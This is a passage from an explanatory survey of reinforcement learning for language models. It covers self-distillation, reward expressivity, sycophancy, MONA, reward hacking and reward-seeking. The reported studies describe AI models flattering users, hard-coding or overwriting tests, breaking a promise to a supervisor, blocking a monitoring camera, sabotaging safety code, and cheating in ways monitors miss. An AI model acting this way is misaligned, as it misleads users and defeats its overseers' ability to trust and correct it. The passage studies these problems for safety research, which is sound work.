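Distributional DAgger contrasted most clearly with outcome rewards on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO, which uses outcome rewards, left the models' test scores unchanged, as expected when every reward is 0. Distributional DAgger used the known solutions as feedback and beat the next best method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 points with the smaller of two models and by 1.4 points with the larger. Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions lowered most scores.

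### Teachers that have seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) likewise gives the teacher a worked solution, on the assumption that this helps it mark the student's work. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this assumption on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

On problems that the models had failed 12 times, the teachers succeeded 41 to 64 per cent of the time with the solution and at most 3 per cent without it. The solution also made them better at continuing an attempt that already contained a mistake. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the share of correct recoveries rose from 66 to 88.5 per cent.

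Yet even with the solution in view, the teachers flagged only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the faulty attempts when asked whether the work so far was correct. A teacher can apparently reach the right answer by following the solution without working out where the student went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence that finding an error can take reasoning, and in self-distillation the teacher writes none. But Qiu and Agarwal's teachers missed most errors even though they could reason at length before giving their verdicts. Token probabilities were no better a guide to mistakes, because in most settings the gap between teacher and student was about as large on correct attempts as on wrong ones.

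OPSD can still produce large gains, and Adhinarta and colleagues traced these gains to another difference between teacher and student. Qwen3 models have a setting that makes them reason at length before answering. The researchers trained a student with this setting off and varied the teacher's setting and the solution the teacher saw. The table gives the student's average score on three mathematics competitions, which was 19.3 per cent before training.

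| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher's long reasoning on | Teacher's long reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| One for another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain depended on the teacher's reasoning setting. Students of teachers with long reasoning wrote several times as much and often reasoned at length despite their own setting. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the same student to 50.0 per cent. Showing the teacher the right solution helped no more than showing it an irrelevant one. Qiu and Agarwal reached a similar conclusion in their own training runs. After 100 steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15 points for students with 4 billion parameters and 9 points for those with 8 billion.

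In these experiments, giving a teacher the solution to another problem lowered its recovery rate after a mistake by 7 to 15 points, so wrong feedback can do harm. The students in the table were unaffected only because their training made so little use of the solution. A method that learned more from its feedback would presumably be harmed more when the feedback was wrong.

The solution can help if training discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from having seen it, as Purified OPSD does. Qiu and Agarwal tested this method with long reasoning turned on for both teacher and student. The two then differed only in that the teacher had seen the solution, so any gain had to come from the solution. After 100 steps, the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model, while the standard version scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below it.

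### Less noise, but a biased direction

Token-level teaching, like one-step temporal-difference learning, reduces noise but introduces bias. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes this comparison only for noise. A teacher's preference gives each token's credit directly, while algorithms such as PPO have to estimate it from the final outcome.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured the noise and bias in each method's updates before training began. They compared each update with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO scored +0.12 and OPSD −0.16. OPSD's updates hardly varied between runs, with a noise measure of at most 0.05, compared with 2 to 4 for GRPO. More data would make GRPO's updates more accurate but would not correct a consistent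 error in OPSD's. The measure is limited because it describes only a tiny first step. OPSD scored just as badly with the long-reasoning teachers that later raised the student's results, and for Olmo 3 the scores were too close to 0 to rank the methods.

The penalties often fall on style, which is one source of bias. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) explain that because the teacher has the solution, it gives low probabilities to words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to avoid them. But a student without the solution may need these words, because they begin the passages in which it checks its work or tries another approach. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also locates the damage where the student is most uncertain.

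Hübotter and colleagues saw the same change as an improvement. Their SDPO models' answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate. In one example, GRPO's answer used "Wait" 25 times, repeated itself and was wrong, while SDPO's was correct and a seventh as long. Both views can be right if hesitation is mostly unhelpful on short questions with four possible answers but useful on long mathematics problems. The evidence that Robert and Qader review points this way, because dense teaching helped on tasks that need little reasoning and hurt on those that need a lot.

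A model's average score can improve even as its solutions become less varied. In one experiment in the review, self-distillation raised the share of problems solved at the first try from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The model became more reliable on familiar problems but lost some rarer solutions. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), students that pick up cues from information they will not have later typically improve at first and then gradually decline, so a short training run can make the method look better than it is.

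The form of the correction can reduce these side effects. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which a critic copied the correct steps of the student's solution word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones in the student's style. Students whose teacher saw this rewritten solution scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw a standard one. The standard solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, even where the student was right, while the rewritten one changed them mainly at the mistakes. This method requires a critic that can find the mistakes, and Qiu and Agarwal's teachers usually could not.

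## What trained and deployed models learn from their rewards

The experiments on language models mostly measured how much training raised a score, but a high score doesn't guarantee the behaviour a designer wanted. The reward may describe the goal badly, or the model may find a way to earn it without doing the task. Even a model that behaves perfectly in training may have learned something that causes unwanted behaviour in new situations.

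### Goals that a reward can express

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when this is true. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything a learner observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

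| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or both are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
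| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions come from the economic theory of rational choice. They guarantee that every history $h$ has a numerical value $u(h)$. The fifth allows the designer to split this value into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

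Here $t$ is the first step, $r(t)$ is its reward and $h$ is everything that follows. The discount factor $\gamma(t)$, which is part of the goal, may differ from step to step.

Without the fifth condition, a designer could still reward each step by how much it changes the value of the history so far. But that reward might depend on the entire history, and the learner would need to remember all of it to interpret the reward. Most algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest situation, action and result.

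*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of episodes. Each way allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a learner faces two situations, with the same two actions available in each, and its designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two situations. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions equally good in each situation, so taking the same action in both situations is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as another example, and notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

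A designer can often avoid these limits by changing what counts as the situation. For example, if the situation includes the direction of the first move, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the task. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that take a task and its environment and either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

Goals with a constraint can fail the independence condition. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest profit it can get while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns 3 but goes one unit over, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays one unit under. Tossing a coin between B and C earns 1.5 on average and meets the budget, while tossing a coin between A and C earns only 0.5, so the firm prefers the coin toss with B. Mixing in C has reversed the firm's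 preference between A and B, so no single reward can represent its goal.

Aversion to risk causes a different problem, because the best choice can then depend on past rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a learner first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its designer scores each policy by its average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the learner can follow it only if it remembers the first result.

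Completeness, the condition that any two outcomes can be compared, may be the hardest for human goals to meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. A designer who puts both into one reward has to set their relative weights, even if nobody believes such weights exist.

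These results show when a suitable reward exists, but not how to find it. They also assume that whoever gives the reward can judge the entire history, whereas people who rate a model's answers usually see only the beginning of it.

### Ratings that come before the consequences

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users. The updated model "validated wrong answers", according to *Reinforcement Learning 101*. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its usual pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour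 was slightly off.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings arrive quickly and in large numbers, and they come from the people the model is supposed to help. But users give them when they read an answer, before they act on it. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound can immediately tell whether the reply is encouraging, but may need a year to find out whether it was right.

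Liang and colleagues studied this problem at Princeton in 2025. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows raters what might follow from a model's advice before they rate it. In one setting, the model acted as a shop assistant, and a customer might ask whether a television had a certain feature when the assistant had no information about it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the television has the feature, and customers rate the assistant from 1 to 5 as follows.

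| Answer | Rating at once | Average rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it does" | 5 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 4 |

The figures are invented, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Training on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied but made the advice less useful to them. Training on ratings given in hindsight increased both satisfaction and usefulness. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In a separate study, human participants also reached their goals more often with the model trained on hindsight ratings, and they rated it higher.

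Waiting for real outcomes would bring back all the difficulties of delayed reward, so RLHS uses a language model to simulate the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even when the model in training produces the simulation, because the rater no longer relies on a forecast influenced by the model's answer. The simulation still has to include the consequences that matter. It is easy to simulate a buyer finding out that a television lacks a feature, but hard to simulate how months of flattery affect someone's judgement.

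### Actions that prepare a later reward

A late reward can also cause trouble because the model has time to influence it. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the final reward, so the model learns to write trivial tests.

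Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2025, which they call MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The algorithm trains each step only on that step's own reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later:

$$\text{ordinary training: } \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+\text{approval}(s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1. The model learns to write thorough tests, because the later success of the program no longer affects how it writes them. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose purpose it can't see, and doesn't have to detect any cheating. TAMER, the method for learning from a trainer's key presses, also relies on a person to consider the later effects of each action.

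The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests and programs. In the second, a model reviewed loan applications in two stages, and ordinary training taught it to pass on information that the first stage should have removed. In the third, a simulated agent learned to block the camera monitoring it. MONA prevented these strategies.

With MONA, the model can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise. If an unusual set of tests led to much better programs, a model trained the ordinary way would learn this from the results, while one trained with MONA would keep following the overseer's low opinion of the tests. Performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. This would be a serious limitation in a game like Go, where the best programs play moves that experts at first misjudge. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step,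 such as flattery.

RLHS and MONA seem to give opposite advice, since RLHS replaces a rater's forecast with consequences and MONA does the reverse, using an overseer's forecast. The safer choice depends on whether the model can more easily manipulate the forecast or the consequences. A shop assistant can easily mislead a customer about a television but can't change the television, so consequences are the safer basis for reward. A model that writes its own tests can change the result by making them trivial, but an overseer who reads the tests can see this, so the overseer's forecast is safer.

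### Frequent rewards and reward hacking

MONA lends some support to the idea that frequent rewards can reduce reward hacking by making a model earn approval at every step, so that it can't reach the end by a forbidden route. But MONA's protection comes from cutting the link between a step and later rewards, and an algorithm that adds up frequent rewards leaves that link in place.

Reward hacking is common in current language models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own reports on recent leading models describe it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists typical forms, including programs with the expected test results written into them, models trained on the test data, and reports that play down problems.

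Models have also learned to exploit rewards for individual steps. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained models on mathematics using a scorer that rated every step, and the models learned to pad their solutions with correct but pointless steps. If each step can earn up to 1, ten useful steps rated 0.9 earn 9, and ten trivial steps rated 0.95 add another 9.5. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles exploited its reward in a similar way. One remedy, similar to potential-based shaping, rewarded the difference between neighbouring scores, so that extra steps no longer raised the total.

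Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding up step scores led a model to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it, and that training soon collapsed. Training went better when they valued a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum. Suppose one solution has ten steps rated 0.9 and a false step rated 0.1, and another has five steps rated 0.8. The sums are 9.1 and 4, so the first solution ranks higher. The worst steps score 0.1 and 0.8, so under the second rule it ranks lower. A model can still exploit this rule if the scorer overrates a step, but it can't make up for a bad step by writing more good ones.

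In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied coding problems where a model could cheat by overwriting the tests. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, instead of all-or-nothing credit, delayed cheating slightly, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the difference was negligible by the end of training.

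How often a reward comes matters less than how easily a model can earn it without doing the task properly. When a learned judge scores each step, the model has many chances to find the judge's mistakes. A check that compares the final answer with the known one is harder to exploit, although it comes only once. Frequent rewards help against reward hacking when each is about as reliable as the final check and the algorithm prevents many small rewards from outweighing a failure.

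Developers can also reduce the reward when an automatic monitor detects cheating, but a model can then learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor hadn't detected. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

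### Whether reward becomes the goal

Reward hacking doesn't by itself show that a model is trying to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained system's aim. In REINFORCE, the reward sets the size of an update, but the formula doesn't require the system to observe or represent the reward. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to rewarded actions, and these might have nothing to do with reward. Similarly, a person may avoid an addictive drug despite knowing that it would be intensely rewarding.

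In a well-known experiment that fits this argument, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned it full reward in training, but it had not adopted either the coin or the reward as its goal. A language model can also cheat out of habit. It might always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work will be scored.

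Language models learn from a lot of text about how developers train and test them, so they can guess what a grader will check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

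Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model may act on a guess about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style $f$ and a developer that preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

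$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

If the first copy uses the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows its developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both the developer and the grader has a gap near 0. The comparison needs both copies because documents about a coding style might make a model use it more, whoever they say prefers it. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not work as well, since a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

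The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow as training continued. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

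| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that this version broke the promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded task completion. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which made a usually dishonest model keep its word. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

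To check the method, the researchers tested it on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model to cheat. That model had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three more models were trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and each sided with the intended party on short programming tasks.

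Turner argued only that reward need not become the aim, so these findings don't refute him. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. This definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. The results also come from unfinished versions of one model. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or the effect may be specific to o3.

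### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In its model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough.

Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 100,000 training attempts in total, split evenly among the kinds of task. In one attempt in ten, the model uses a trick that works only in that kind of task. In one attempt in a thousand, it works out what the grader rewards and does that, which succeeds in every kind of task. With a single kind of task, the trick is rewarded 10,000 times and the general strategy 100 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick is rewarded 10 times, while the general strategy is still rewarded 100 times. If practising the general strategy in one kind of task strengthens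 it in all the others, training will then strengthen it more than any single trick. The same would be true of other strategies that work everywhere, including an honest effort to do what the user asked.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and the measurements let them compare and test those arguments. The framework concerns how common a trait becomes, so it doesn't conflict with Turner's account of how a reward acts on a model. Both describe training as strengthening whatever produced rewarded behaviour, and both leave open which process will gain most when several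 produce the same behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do well in training, with no particular reason to expect it over the others. For example, a model might instead aim to influence which version of itself the developer deploys. Such a model could behave just like a reward-seeker until the two aims called for different actions.

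### One reward with different lessons

An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 provides the clearest evidence that a reward doesn't determine what a model learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the loopholes. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

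They then repeated the training, this time telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the tasks, the rewards and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same. Under the first prompt, a model that cheats has reason to think its developers would forbid it, and training may strengthen a general willingness to do forbidden things. That seems less likely when the prompt permits cheating.

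This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes the meaning of a reward but not its timing, frequency or size. People who train a virtual dog also use rewards as messages, and what a message teaches depends on how the learner interprets it. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite evidence that it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. It also doesn't stop the cheating during training, so a developer who wants working programs still has to close the loopholes.

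### Is reward the right thing to design?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues that reward function design should become its own research field. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect. If a designer flips its sign, a system that would have learned to win at a board game learns to lose. Yet textbooks devote most of their space to maximising a reward and very little to choosing one.

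Byrnes is especially concerned about rewards that depend only on a system's outward behaviour. Training can penalise only the lies that somebody detects, so he expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. He points to people as a possible alternative, since they have innate rewards and yet, at least sometimes, feel compassion and follow norms when nobody is watching. He thinks some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, though nothing has happened outside their head. Researchers don't yet know how to build a reward like this for a machine, or whether it would have the same effect.

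His argument mainly concerns future systems that learn most of what they know through reinforcement learning. The board-game program is a good example, because its goal comes entirely from the reward. A language model also learns from other sources. It first learns to predict text, which teaches it how people describe good and bad conduct. It then trains on demonstrations, and some developers also use written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* says the constitution is a training input that helps generate data, not a description of the finished model.

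These earlier stages also affect what a reward later reinforces. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern. If an honest method and a cheat both earn full reward, but the model initially uses the honest method nine times as often, the honest method is rewarded nine times as often. Demonstrations of honest work can therefore protect a model from learning to cheat. This protection weakens on hard problems, where honest attempts mostly fail and the cheat always works.

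Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that it now takes more computation than the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Beam, a recent model, was trained for just under four weeks in the first stage on 6,144 processors, then for four weeks with reinforcement learning on about 10,500. Computation is only a rough measure of how much each stage influences a model, since much of it goes into generating attempts, each of which may yield very little information. Still, the o3 experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can change which instructions a model follows. The late version had read documents describing what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but it often followed the preferences attributed to the grader instead.

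Written principles don't remove the need to design rewards. Developers often have a model judge answers against the principles and then train on its judgments, so the principles become a reward with the usual weaknesses. The results can still be good. OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and found that the improvement extended to situations unlike those in training and persisted under pressure from hostile users.

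Byrnes's case is therefore stronger for language models than it would have been when reinforcement learning was a brief final stage of training. But the Anthropic experiment is evidence against designing the reward function in isolation. Changing the prompt changed what the model learned, even though the same code computed the rewards in both training runs.
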